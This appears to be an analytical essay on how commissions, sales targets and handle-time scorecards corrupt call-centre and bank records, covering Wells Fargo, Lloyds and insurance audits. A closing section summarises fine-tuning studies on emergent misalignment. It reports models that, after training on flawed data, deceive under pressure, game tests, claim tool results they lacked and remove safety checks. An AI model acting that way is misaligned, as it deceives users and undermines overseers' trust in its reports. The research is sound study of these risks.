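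If the spread is real, the comparison proposed earlier, between a clone of staff on commission and a clone of similar staff on flat wages, may understate the effect of commission. Flat-wage staff who share a room with commissioned colleagues may have picked up some of their habits. It would be safer to take the flat-wage records from a different site.

### False entries in the call log

For the working paper *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors* (2016), Flory, Leibbrandt and List hired 81 people in Chicago for a single fundraising shift of two and a half hours. The callers did not learn the pay scheme until they arrived, so it could not affect who turned up.

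Each caller received a list with two strangers from the phone book for every past donor, and instructions to ring everyone in order. Callers reported pledges from only 0.6% of strangers, against 7.1% of past donors, so those who wanted pledges were tempted to skip strangers and tick a box to record calls they hadn't made. After each shift, the researchers compared the ticked boxes with the phones' dialling records. Callers had no particular reason to expect this check.

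Of 16 callers paid a flat $12 an hour, half made at least one false entry. Another 16 were paid $8 an hour, plus $8 more if they raised more in pledges than a paired rival, and 94% of them made at least one false entry. Some false entries hurt the rival, who would work from the same list later. Ticking "no answer" left the stranger on the list for the rival to call, while ticking "disconnected" removed them. The share of callers who falsely ticked "no answer" was 31% under flat pay and 63% under competitive pay, but with so few callers the difference is not significant at the 5% level.

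These percentages include anyone who made at least one false entry, so they make the practice look more pervasive than it was. Under the competitive scheme, men made an average of 6 false entries and women 3.3. A typical caller worked through about 53 strangers, which suggests that nearly everyone cheated, but on only about one entry in ten.

The callers also avoided some kinds of cheating that would have earned them more money. They almost never removed past donors from the list to sabotage a rival, and there was no sign that they invented pledges or inflated the amounts, although the organisers had made this easy. Flory and colleagues infer that norms restrained them. But half the callers on flat pay made false entries with no money to gain, perhaps to look diligent or, in some cases, by mistake.

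A third group, of 32 callers, received base pay of $16 an hour, more than the advertisement had promised, plus the same $8 prize for beating a rival. In this group, 69% made false entries, which is not significantly different from the flat-pay group. Flory and colleagues interpret the fall from 94% as reciprocity, with callers treating the employer, and even their rivals, better in return for a gift. The fall is borderline significant ($p = 0.052$), and the experiment can't show whether the goodwill would have lasted beyond a single shift. The result suggests that a bonus may do less damage when it is added to good base pay than when it replaces it, so a complete description of the incentives would include base pay as well as the bonus rate.

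Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002), in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, varied how closely an employer checked on its call-centre staff. A significant fraction of the staff behaved as "rational cheaters", making more false claims when the employer checked fewer claims. But a substantial proportion did not respond to the change. Two batches of transcripts from the same desk, on the same commission, could therefore differ because the employer checked fewer claims during one of them, and only some of the agents would account for the difference.

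### Handle time and transfers

The evidence on time pressure is observational and comes from two banks' call centres. In *Statistical Analysis of a Telephone Call Center*, Brown, Gans and colleagues (2005) studied records of every call in 1999 at an Israeli bank's small call centre. About 450,000 callers asked for an agent that year, and about 80% of them reached one. From January to October, 7% of conversations with agents lasted less than ten seconds.

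The centre's manager investigated and found that the main cause was agents hanging up on customers to get extra rest. Management acted in October, and the figure was 2% in November and December. If nothing else relevant changed, agents had been hanging up on roughly one customer in twenty.

Brown and colleagues add that such conduct is not uncommon and often results from schemes that put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls an agent handles. They are describing the industry in general, and they don't report how the bank paid or judged its agents. A wish for more rest could by itself explain what the manager found. The case shows that agents sometimes hang up on substantial numbers of customers, but it doesn't show that a handle-time target made them do it.

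If an agent immediately hangs up on 5% of customers, the average handle time falls by about 5%, and a manager who sees only the average could easily mistake this for a modest improvement.

An agent can also shorten a call by transferring it. Hathaway (2022), in an article for the contact-centre trade site ICMI, warns managers that a scorecard that overemphasises handle time may encourage agents to pass their customers on to someone else. The warning draws on work at an American bank, which *The Gatekeeper's Dilemma* (Hathaway, Kagan and Dada, 2021) describes in more detail. The bank's managers noticed that when customers asked for help with access to online banking, a common request, some agents transferred 4% of them to a colleague and others 37%. In April 2018 the managers introduced a new scorecard, which affected agents' bonuses and shifts.

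Under the productivity part of the scorecard, each call starts at 80 points. It earns up to 20 more if the agent resolves or transfers it in less than 85% of the average handle time for that kind of call, and loses 20 if the agent transfers it. A quick solution can score 100, a slow solution or a quick transfer 80, and a slow transfer 60. An agent with a difficult customer can score the same by transferring the call immediately as by taking as long as needed to resolve it. Working on the problem for a while and then transferring the call scores lowest, even though that may be what the customer needs.

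In the six months after the change, the median agent's transfer rate for these requests fell about a third, from 13.6% to 8.9%. The year-on-year figures show a similar fall, from 13.9% to 9.8%. There was no comparison group, so something else could have contributed. The published figures also don't show whether customers were better off. Some presumably avoided explaining their problem twice, but others may have stayed with an agent who could not solve it.

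Hathaway and colleagues then tested transfer penalties in an online experiment. The 273 participants whose answers they analysed came from a crowdwork platform and played the part of agents. A first attempt at a customer's problem took 10 units of time and worked half the time. If it failed, the participant could transfer the customer and start on the next one, or make another attempt, which took $\tau$ units and always worked. A solution earned 100 points and a transfer cost $c$ points. Always transferring after a failure earns, per unit of time,

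$$\frac{50 - 0.5c}{10}, \qquad \text{while always continuing earns} \qquad \frac{100}{10 + 0.5\tau}.$$

With $\tau = 25$ and no penalty, transferring is worth 5 points and not transferring is worth 4.44. With $\tau = 30$ and a penalty of 10, the values are 4.5 and 4. Transferring is worth 12.5% more in both cases, so people who cared only about points should transfer equally often, but participants transferred in 65% of cases without the penalty and 55% with it. Hathaway and colleagues estimate that when the two options were worth the same, having a penalty cut transfers by about 14 percentage points. The effect nearly vanished when transferring was clearly the better choice.

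Real agents may not react as crowdworkers do, but if they do, a small penalty can have a larger effect than its size suggests, mostly in borderline cases, where it is hard to say afterwards what the agent should have done. A chatbot trained on the bank's records from after April 2018 would probably be slower to pass a customer to a colleague than one trained on earlier records.

### A bonus that changed little on average

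In April 2011 the Dutch call centre of a multinational phone company began paying agents a quarterly bonus for customer satisfaction. *Making the right call* (Clemens and Sauermann, 2025) studies 388 agents in the months before and after the change. The company called back randomly chosen customers and asked how likely they were to recommend it, on a scale from 0 to 10. An agent's score was the share of customers who answered 9 or 10 minus the share who answered 6 or less. Agents who cleared the lowest threshold earned a bonus of 4.8% of their quarterly wages, and those above the highest threshold earned 12%.

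This measure is closer to the customer's interest than sales or handle time. It is also harder to manipulate, because agents could not tell which customers the company would ring back.

The bonus had no measurable effect on satisfaction overall. Clemens and Sauermann estimate a change of −0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the margin of error allows for a gain of at most about 0.03. Calls became about 25 seconds longer, from an average of 333 seconds. The multitask model would predict this, because handle time had weighed heavily in the annual appraisals that the bonus replaced but did not count towards the bonus. The longer calls cost the company money but did not necessarily make customers worse off.

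The average combines different results for stronger and weaker agents. Those who had scored above the median on satisfaction and speed combined before the change raised their satisfaction scores by 11% without slowing down. The others took 38 seconds longer per call, and their satisfaction scores did not improve. In several of the paper's alternative analyses, those scores fell. These agents may have tried to earn the bonus without knowing how.

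Some of this evidence is weak. Agents joined the scheme at different times, depending on their contracts and length of service. Those outside it received a bonus for their department's results, so the comparison is with a weaker incentive rather than with none. The two groups' call lengths were already moving differently in some earlier months. When Clemens and Sauermann looked only at agents who were there both before and after the change, the better agents' gain was similar in size but no longer statistically significant. Still, the study does not support the idea that any individual bonus will spoil the records, and the bonus may have improved the records of some staff.

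Paying for quantity need not reduce quality. Al-Ubaydli and Andersen call the evidence for the multitask prediction mixed, and report laboratory and field experiments in which piece rates raised both. They argue that workers are unsure how well the employer can check their work, and take an offer of piece rates as a sign that it can check well. This would fit Nagin and colleagues' finding that some staff behave better under closer monitoring. If so, the effect could wear off once workers discover that nobody is checking.

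### How much of this a transcript would show

Outright misconduct affected 1% to 5% of contacts in these call centres on most of the available figures, though the rate for pushing may have been 15% of answered calls. Commission more than doubled the rates of misconduct in the one experiment based on listening to what callers said. Changes in ordinary discretion, such as whether to transfer a customer, were less dramatic but affected more of the work.

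Callers may push donors in a small share of all calls but a much larger share of the calls where a donor hesitates. A caller can push only a donor who hesitates, and many calls never reach that point. If donors hesitated in one commissioned call in ten, pushing in 3.5% of all commissioned calls would mean pushing in 35% of the calls with a hesitation. A clone learns the rate for each situation, so it would push hesitant donors 35% of the time. Gallen and colleagues don't report the rate for hesitant donors, so one can't tell whether sampling at low temperature would remove the habit.

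Pushing and asking the wrong person are both visible in the words, since transcribers could spot them from the caller's side of the conversation alone. A perfect clone of all the transcribed calls, sampling at temperature 1, would push in 2.6% of similar calls, the rate in the recordings as a whole. Because such rates are low, an auditor would need about 900 test conversations with each clone to tell one that pushes in 3.5% of calls from one that pushes in 1.46%, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level. The test would be much quicker if all the simulated donors hesitated.

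Hang-ups leave transcripts with little more than a greeting. People preparing training data will probably discard these transcripts, and Brown and colleagues suggest dropping calls under ten seconds when analysing service times. If the transcripts stay in, a model trained only on the words would not learn to hang up, but a model that can close a chat might learn to close it early.

It is easy to see whether an agent transferred a call, but hard to see whether the scorecard distorted that decision. An agent who keeps trying looks conscientious, whether they expected to solve the problem or wanted to avoid losing 20 points. Every call at the American bank might pass review, and the change shows up only in a comparison of transfer rates before and after the new scorecard. Deleting bad transcripts would therefore not remove this kind of distortion.

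Flory and colleagues found false entries for calls that never took place. Those calls have no transcripts, so a model trained on conversations could not learn the habit of faking them. But the entries do appear in the call log, and companies also want software that fills in the log after each contact. A model trained to do that from past entries could learn to write "no answer" for people nobody had called.

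## Mis-selling cases and audits of sales advice

Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo faked bank accounts, much as the Chicago callers logged conversations they had never had. In the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, signed in February 2020, the bank admitted that it opened millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and other products between 2002 and 2016. It agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the criminal investigation and related civil actions.

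Investigators in mis-selling cases can see internal emails and account records that researchers rarely get. But regulators pick firms where something has gone wrong, so the cases can't show how common the behaviour is elsewhere. Audit studies, in which trained people pose as customers, give a better idea of ordinary advice.

### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

From 1998, the Community Bank, the division that ran Wells Fargo's branches, had a strategy to "cross-sell", or sell more products to existing customers. Wells Fargo published the average number of products per household as proof that this worked. It told investors that it started from what customers needed, but it gave branch staff volume targets for basic products such as savings accounts and debit cards. Many employees believed that missing a target would lead to a poor appraisal, discipline or dismissal. By about 2010, people in various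 parts of the division thought the targets were far too high to meet with products that customers wanted or would use.

Staff called many of the ways they got around this problem "gaming". They forged signatures to open accounts and applied for credit cards in customers' names. They created PINs to activate debit cards that customers hadn't asked for, because an active card let them open an online banking profile, which the bank also rewarded. To check that sales were real, the bank gave credit for some accounts only once they held money, so staff moved money there from the customer's other accounts without asking, or deposited their own. This was known as "simulated funding".

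Other practices needed the customer's agreement. Staff talked customers into opening duplicate accounts that staff knew they didn't want or intend to use. The bank gave staff sales credit for a bill-payment service only after a payment had gone through, so they encouraged customers to make a token one. These practices required no forgery, and the resulting records would show a willing customer.

Senior managers in the division knew about the gaming from 2002, when the bank fired a group of employees at a branch in Fort Collins, Colorado. An internal investigator called it a "growing plague" in 2004. By 2012, regional executives were regularly telling the division's head that the goals were too high. One senior colleague suggested ending incentive pay for unfunded accounts and unused debit cards, but the division's head would not fundamentally change the sales model.

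The bank also admitted that this executive promoted managers who tolerated and encouraged the violations, and held them up as models of success. Between 2011 and 2016 it fired over 5,300 employees for sales ethics violations that involved customers. Almost all the dismissals and resignations were at branch level. A company that used its personnel files to find trustworthy examples would therefore have failed to exclude many of the people responsible, and might have taken its first examples from the branches it admired most.

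The published figures were no more reliable. Products per household rose by 0.11 in 2013, and the bank told investors it had set a record. Of that rise, 0.04 came from adding another product to the count, and the rest from products that nobody had used for at least a year.

Fake sales also made the next year's goals harder. Suppose a branch opens 1,000 accounts, 100 of them fake, and the bank then asks for 5% more. The branch must raise its genuine sales from 900 to 1,050, or almost 17%, to meet the new goal honestly. Wells Fargo admitted that its goals rarely allowed for fake sales, which added to the pressure to game them. Sales records from later years of such a scheme could therefore be more distorted than earlier ones, even if the pay formula never changed.

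None of this gives a mis-selling rate that we could expect a clone to reproduce. The bank admitted to "millions" of bad accounts, but the agreement doesn't give the total number opened. Managers recognised that as many as 10% of the products in the cross-sell figure had gone unused for a year. Some customers may have wanted those products anyway, and the 10% leaves out unused accounts the bank had already closed.

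### Corrupted satisfaction surveys

Customer satisfaction surveys can miss bad sales if staff can alter customers' contact details. At Wells Fargo, some staff changed the phone numbers, email addresses or postal addresses on account-opening documents. This helped hide unauthorised accounts from customers and stopped satisfaction surveys from reaching them, so the results left out the people with most reason to complain.

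Suppose one banker opens 100 accounts, 20 of them without permission, while a colleague opens 80 genuine ones. If 90% of customers with genuine accounts are satisfied, but only 10% of those with unauthorised accounts are, the first banker would score 74% in a survey that reached everyone, and the second 90%. If the first banker changes the contact details on the 20 unauthorised accounts so that the survey can't reach those customers, both score 90%, and the first has opened 25% more accounts. Surveying more customers wouldn't correct this, because the bank still couldn't reach those 20.

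Agents at the Dutch phone company couldn't tell which customers would get a survey call, which gave the survey some protection. But random selection doesn't help if a seller can replace the phone number of every customer who might object. The survey has to use contact details that the seller can't edit.

It isn't clear how often Wells Fargo staff entered false contact details to keep customers from being surveyed. Millions of customer accounts had a Wells Fargo email address, a generic and incorrect phone number, or the address of a branch or an employee's home. Some bankers may just have been filling in a required field for a customer without an email address. The bank admitted only that staff had sometimes acted to keep customers from finding out about unauthorized accounts, including by preventing surveys.

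The OCC's *Recommended Decision* (2022), in which an administrative judge recommended penalties for the division's former risk officer, describes an allegation about changed phone numbers raised inside the bank in February 2014. It also describes the bank adding such changes to its routine monitoring. The bank had paused that monitoring in November 2013 and did not resume its checks for simulated funding until July 2014. Anyone using misconduct flags to clean the records would need to know about such gaps, since a month may have no flags only because the bank wasn't checking.

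### Salaries and bonuses at Lloyds

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Lloyds TSB and Bank of Scotland, both part of Lloyds Banking Group, £28 million for poor control of advisers' incentives between January 2010 and March 2012 (*Final Notice*, 2013). The advisers sold investments and protection insurance, such as life and critical illness cover. The FCA found a significant risk that they would sell customers products they didn't need, but it did not measure how often they had.

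Even the basic salary depended on sales. A Lloyds TSB adviser on £33,706 could move up a tier by reaching 138% of target for three quarters in a row. From January 2011, an adviser who kept missing 90% of target over nine months could drop one tier to £25,927, or two tiers to £18,189. About a quarter of Lloyds TSB advisers changed tier in 2011.

The bonus had a sharp threshold. The same adviser would earn nothing for 99% of the target over three months, but 100% would earn £420 for the month. The sale that crossed the threshold could also trigger a second bonus, making it worth about £980. After that, each further 1% of target added only about £28. Advisers could see their sales every day and their points at least every week, so they knew when a sale could take them over the threshold. A model could not learn from the conversation that one customer was worth £980 to the adviser and the next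 £28.

The Lloyds TSB scheme also gave more points for life insurance with a longer term. A ten-year policy with level cover at £420 a year earned 630 points, and a twenty-year policy at the same premium would have earned 1,260. Many customers have good reasons to want twenty years of cover, so a reviewer could pass every conversation even if the scheme was distorting advice. As with the transfers at the American bank, the distortion would show up in the average term advisers recommended.

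Advisers also had to pass what the banks called a "risk gateway" to receive a bonus. It was supposed to screen out bad sellers by adding up risk points on ten measures, and advisers with 75 points or more failed. Until July 2011, Lloyds TSB's version counted every sale the bank hadn't checked by hand as suitable. If an adviser made 100 sales and the bank checked two and failed both, the adviser's pass rate was 98%.

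In that version, unsuitable advice could add at most 25 points, while selling almost nothing added 40. An adviser near the limit could therefore pass the gateway, which looked like a measure of quality, by selling more, even if the extra sales were also unsuitable.

At Lloyds TSB, 71% of 1,211 advisers received a monthly bonus at least once even though the bank had found a high proportion of their checked sales unsuitable or potentially unsuitable. The equivalent figures were 32% at Halifax and 39% at Bank of Scotland. At Lloyds TSB, 229 advisers received a bonus even though all their checked sales had failed.

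These figures sound worse than they are, because the banks checked so few files that one failure could count as a high proportion. In about three-quarters of the cases where a Lloyds TSB adviser got a bonus despite a failed file that month, only one file had failed. Suppose 10% of an adviser's sales are unsuitable, the bank checks one sale a month, and the adviser earns a bonus in half of all months. The chance that a given month has both a bonus and a failed check is 5%, so the chance of at least one such month in 27 is $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or 75%. The seven-in-ten figure is therefore compatible with a fairly modest rate of bad advice. But it does show that a bonus was poor evidence of good advice, since advisers could get one even when the bank had already found a problem.

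The banks later re-examined sales by the 420 advisers they considered riskiest, about 12% of the total, which gives a better estimate of how often this group gave unsuitable advice. In the early results, reviewers marked 54% of files as potentially unsuitable. After contacting some of the customers, the banks projected that only 14% would prove unsuitable. If so, roughly three-quarters of the sales that looked suspect on paper were acceptable. A company that deleted every suspect example from its training data would also lose a lot of good advice.

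Advisers may have earned the largest bonuses without mis-selling. One Halifax adviser earned a £30,485 bonus in a single quarter of 2010 by reaching 197% of target. The FCA didn't find that these sales were bad, but it criticised the banks for not doing extra checks on their highest sellers.

### Sales timed to a target

Halifax checked one group of advisers whose timing looked suspicious. In May 2011, 31 advisers were at risk of dropping a salary tier, and all of them avoided it by selling more in June. Reviewers had concerns about four of them, including sales to the advisers' own families and several sales on one day in the last week of the quarter. In the worst case, an adviser who owed the bank nearly £5,000 in bonus advances sold himself and his wife more insurance than they could apparently afford. The review found no such concerns about the other 27, so a late surge in sales is a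 reason to look more closely but not proof of mis-selling.

The customer doesn't always lose from this kind of timing. *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studies a large business software company where commission rates rose steeply with a salesperson's sales in the quarter. Salespeople timed deals to suit the commission schedule, and agreed to lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them more. Larkin estimates that the mispricing cost the company 6% to 8% of revenue. A model cloned from those negotiations might learn to give discounts too readily, which would hurt the company that deployed it more than its customers.

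### Payment protection insurance

The largest British mis-selling case concerned payment protection insurance (PPI), which is meant to cover a borrower's repayments after events such as illness or redundancy. The FCA's *Lloyds Banking Group fined £117m for failing to handle PPI complaints fairly* reports that firms paid £19.2 billion between January 2011 and March 2015 to customers who complained about how they had been sold PPI. Lloyds alone had set aside £12 billion by the end of 2014. These sums show how large the problem became across the industry, but not what share of sales were bad.

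A company that used complaints to identify bad sales could also be misled by how Lloyds handled them. In March 2012 Lloyds instructed complaint handlers to assume that its PPI sales processes were sound unless they heard otherwise, and it didn't tell them about failings it already knew of. Some handlers relied on this instruction to dismiss customers' accounts. During the period the FCA investigated, Lloyds rejected 37% of complaints, a significant number of them unfairly, so a rejected complaint is weak evidence that the original sale was good. A model trained on the handlers' decisions could also learn to side with the bank. In this case the bias came from a written instruction, regardless of how the handlers were paid.

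### Audits of ordinary advice

Regulators take enforcement action against only a few of the many firms with similar pay schemes. Nearly all the firms in the FSA's review had risky pay schemes, but the FSA referred only one for enforcement, which the FCA later confirmed was Lloyds. Researchers who pose as customers can test advisers without waiting for a scandal, and they can decide in advance what good advice would be.

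*Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) audited the advice of life insurance agents in India. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, while whole-life insurance also works as a form of saving. Whole-life policies paid agents much more commission, but a customer could get over six times as much value for the same money by buying term insurance and putting the rest in a savings account.

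The researchers trained people to visit agents, describe their needs and ask for a recommendation. In 60 pilot visits by customers who needed term insurance, agents gave the right advice 9% of the time. In later experiments, agents recommended clearly inferior products in 60% to 90% of visits, depending on what the customer said.

Bad advice was the norm among these agents, whereas outright misconduct was not the norm in the call centres. A model trained to imitate these agents would therefore have few good examples to learn from. If there were only two options and the model recommended the wrong one 90% of the time, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise that rate to about 99%.

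The first main experiment tested why agents gave this advice. It involved 299 visits, according to IFMR LEAD (2011), an Indian research organisation. The researchers randomly varied which product suited the customer's needs and, separately, which one the customer seemed to prefer. The stated preference affected the advice as much as the need did, even when the preference was mistaken, although an agent matching people to products should respond only to the need.

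Anagol and colleagues found that sales agents went along with customers' mistaken preferences even when the more suitable product paid the agent more. They suggest that contradicting customers may be a bad way to close a sale. A clone of these agents could learn the same habit, because both the customer's need and the mistaken preference appear in the conversation. An auditor who checked only whether the clone steered people towards high-commission products would miss it. To detect it, the auditor would have to hold the customer's need fixed and change the stated preference.

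In the other experiments, agents gave better advice to customers who mentioned having already spoken to another agent, and worse advice to those who seemed to know less about insurance. A clone could learn both patterns from the text. Its developers might then get good answers in their tests, because they ask informed questions, while less knowledgeable customers get worse advice.

The study also followed a rule change in July 2010 that made agents disclose their commission on policies linked to stock-market investments. Agents became much less likely to recommend those policies and switched to whole-life policies, whose commissions were higher and remained hidden. A clone trained on transcripts from before the rule would therefore recommend a different product from one trained on transcripts from after it, but neither product suited most of the customers in the study.

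Every agent in the Indian study worked for commission, so the study can't show how much better the advice would have been on flat pay. Some agents may not have understood the products, but ignorance probably doesn't explain all the bad advice, since mentioning a rival improved the advice and the disclosure rule changed it. The audits also didn't measure a possible benefit of commission, that it gives agents a reason to persuade people to buy insurance at all.

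Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to financial advisers in the United States. Some auditors presented portfolios with a flaw that benefited the adviser financially, such as chasing funds that had recently done well. Others presented portfolios that went against the adviser's interests, such as index funds with very low fees. The advisers often reinforced mistakes that profited them. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients who already had a diversified, cheap portfolio.

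The American advisers were therefore willing to argue with clients whose views were correct, whereas the Indian agents often went along with customers' mistaken beliefs. Both groups had something to sell and gave poor advice, but models cloned from them would make different mistakes. It would be hard to design one test for "sales bias" that caught both.

Experts can disagree about what counts as bad advice. Anagol and colleagues describe a study for the European Commission that rated almost 60% of advice unsuitable, based on 1,200 mystery-shopper visits to advisers across 27 countries. They object that the study treated recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, although under standard theory a diversified portfolio should include shares. If a company used that study's standard to filter its training records, it would delete some sensible advice and teach the model to be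 too cautious.

### What a model could learn from the conversations

Like the false entries in the Chicago call log, some of these practices leave nothing in a conversation for a model to copy. They divide roughly as follows.

| Practice | Visible in the conversation? | Trace in other records |
|---|---|---|
| Talking a customer into a duplicate account | Yes | An account that nobody uses |
| Asking for a token bill payment | Yes | A payment just after the service starts |
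| Recommending whole-life insurance and leaving out term | Yes, if the reader knows what is missing | The policy and the commission |
| Forging a customer's consent | No | Signatures and account-opening forms |
| Simulated funding | No | A transfer of exactly the minimum, then no activity |
| Changing contact details | No | A bank email address on a customer's file |
| Selling a policy to oneself | No | A policy in the adviser's own name |

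Omissions are the hardest of these to spot, and a clone copies them easily. If agents never mention term insurance, the model has no examples to copy and will probably leave it out too. A reviewer who reads the transcript may see a polite and accurate description of a whole-life policy. They have to know that term insurance is cheaper and would suit this customer to recognise the problem.

Forgery and sham funding can still damage conversation data, because they affect which conversations the company counts as successful. Suppose a customer comes in to pay a bill and chats with the banker, who afterwards opens a savings account in the customer's name without asking. The sales system records a success, although the conversation contained no selling. A model trained on the transcript would not learn to forge anything, but a company that selected transcripts by sales would favour this banker's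 conversations because of sales they did not produce.

If a company trains a model on staff actions in its account system and gives it permission to open accounts, the model could learn to open accounts that customers didn't ask for.

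## Experiments that train models on flawed demonstrations

Researchers have fine-tuned language models on deliberately bad examples to test whether a model trained on bad conduct would merely repeat it or would also misbehave in ways that nobody demonstrated. Pay studies and audits can't show this because they describe only what staff did. Other models wrote most of the examples used in the experiments.

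In the best-known experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. When Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that the user requested insecure code for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

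Training on bad advice has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Training on incorrect answers in any of these fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly incorrect answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

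This goes beyond copying actions, but it doesn't show that a model takes on its demonstrators' aim. A model trying to earn commission would steer conversations towards a sale and would have no reason to praise dictators. These models seem to have picked up something more like the general character of someone who gives bad advice on purpose.

Reward hacking, or scoring well on the measure of a task without doing the task, is a closer parallel to staff who game a sales target. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied it in *School of Reward Hacks*. According to the summary in *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), learning to hack harmless tasks led to misaligned behaviour more generally.

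Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic examples of code that passed its tests by changing the tests, skipping them or hard-coding the expected answers. The model gave no misaligned answers to their broad questions. But compared with a model trained on honest code, it more often claimed results from tools it didn't have, made up facts about events after its training, and removed safety checks that got in the way of its task. If training on staff records has a similar effect, a model cloned from people who gamed their targets would not become broadly misaligned, but it might become less honest in work that nobody had gamed.

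### Bad advice and lying under pressure

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested honesty directly. They fine-tuned three open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B) on about 5,000 coding, 10,000 maths or 7,000 medical examples. Each dataset came in correct, subtly wrong and severely wrong versions.

The main test, MASK, uses a plain question to establish what a model believes, then puts the model in a situation that pressures it to say something else. In one case, a model acknowledged that a product contained harmful substances but told customers it was healthy. A model scores higher on honesty the more often its statements under pressure match its beliefs. A second test, DeceptionBench, has about 180 questions and checks whether the model's final answer contradicts its beliefs and written reasoning.

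On the part of MASK that supplies the model with facts, Llama scored 47.8 before this training. It scored 56.9 after training on correct maths examples and 34.3 after training on wrong ones. With medical data, the scores were 55.1 and 38.0. In both subjects, correct examples made the model more honest and wrong examples made it less honest.

The largest and most consistent falls came from financial and legal advice, which are also the closest to what a sales desk does. Hu and colleagues report these scores for finance:

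| Model | Untrained | Correct advice | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 21.2 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8 | 64.2 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 32.1 | 39.1 | 20.8 | 12.8 |

Other results went the opposite way. On the disinformation part of MASK, training on severely wrong medical data raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 44.1 to 98.4 and Qwen3 32B's from 28.0 to a perfect 100. Correct medical data also raised the scores, to 85.6 and 75.2, so the style of the medical answers probably matters as well as their accuracy. Insecure code made Qwen2.5 7B more honest about supplied facts than secure code did (53.3 against 43.1). On questions about statistics, even correct training data cut Qwen2.5 7B's score from 50 to between 9 and 15, so comparing a fine-tuned model only with the model before fine-tuning could not show whether errors in the data caused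 the fall.

DeceptionBench gave weaker results. Llama's deception rate was 34.5% after severely wrong medical training, against 22.2% after correct medical training and 26.9% before either. The difference between the two trained versions is hard to attribute to chance, but the difference between the wrongly trained model and the untrained one could easily be chance. Qwen2.5 7B deceived slightly less after severely wrong maths training (20.0%) than after correct maths training (21.7%).

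Both tests give the model a motive to lie, so a lower score shows that the model lies more readily when given a motive, not that it has acquired one of its own. That could still matter to a company that instructs its chatbot to sell.

### Small shares of bad data

Real training sets mix good and bad examples. Hu and colleagues added wrong medical answers to 10,000 ordinary instruction-following examples in varying proportions. Llama's score for honesty about supplied facts was 62.8 with no bad data, 50.4 with 1%, 43.1 with 2% and 33.9 with 20%.

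The paper's main claim is that training data that is 1% bad can cut honesty by more than 20%. That figure is based on Qwen2.5 7B, which fell 25% below its score before this training. With 1% bad data, Llama was still slightly more honest than before this training, though less honest than it would have been with ordinary data alone.

Llama's deception rate on DeceptionBench showed no steady trend. It was 25.7% with no bad data, 21.1% with 5%, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 18.9% to 26.3% as the share of bad data went from zero to 20%. But when Hu and colleagues used a different set of ordinary examples, no share of bad data raised Qwen's rate by more than 0.3 percentage points. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, maths and programming barely fell, so a company that tested only its chatbot's competence would not have noticed any loss of honesty.

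Broad misalignment seems to need more bad data than this. In mixtures of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues first saw it when 25% of the health answers were bad, or 75% of the code. With 5% bad data, the model's answers still looked aligned, but an internal feature linked to misalignment had already become more active.

If these thresholds carried over, records from the call centres discussed earlier would contain too little misconduct to cause broad misalignment, since most measured rates there were 1% to 5%. Records from the Indian insurance agents, who gave mostly bad advice, could cause it. But the thresholds come from one model and two kinds of data.

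Users can also be a source of bad training data. Hu and colleagues simulated an AI therapist that retrains on its own conversations. A language model played users in 50 scenarios and rated the therapist's replies. Some users were benign, while others were biased towards replies that went along with a harmful wish. The researchers then trained Llama on the 10,000 best-rated conversations. Its deception rate was 27.9% when no users were biased, 30.5% when 10% were, 28.8% when 20% were, 33.5% when half were and 36.5% when all were.

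Hu and colleagues emphasise the effect of the first 10%, but that was about five more deceptive answers on a test of 180 questions, and the rate fell again at 20%. The rise across the whole range is more convincing. It resembles the way the Indian agents went along with customers' mistaken preferences, although the therapist had no commission to earn.

### When the spread stays narrow

How far bad training spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training data. They express each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse,

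$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r$ is the rate of misbehaviour. The average over all datasets ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts showed almost no change. (The near-zero result may reflect the training method, which adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of that model's 64 layers.)

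Deception rose most consistently. Its increase was the largest change for nine of the 13 datasets. It rose substantially even in Gemma-4-31B, which otherwise hardly changed. That model's $\Delta$ for deception was 0.425, so if it had deceived in 50% of the test cases before training, it would have done so in 71% afterwards. Betley and colleagues' eight questions can miss such changes. Training on one set of wrong maths answers produced no misaligned replies to those questions, but a deception shift of 0.31. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and data only once, so some of the differences between models could be chance.

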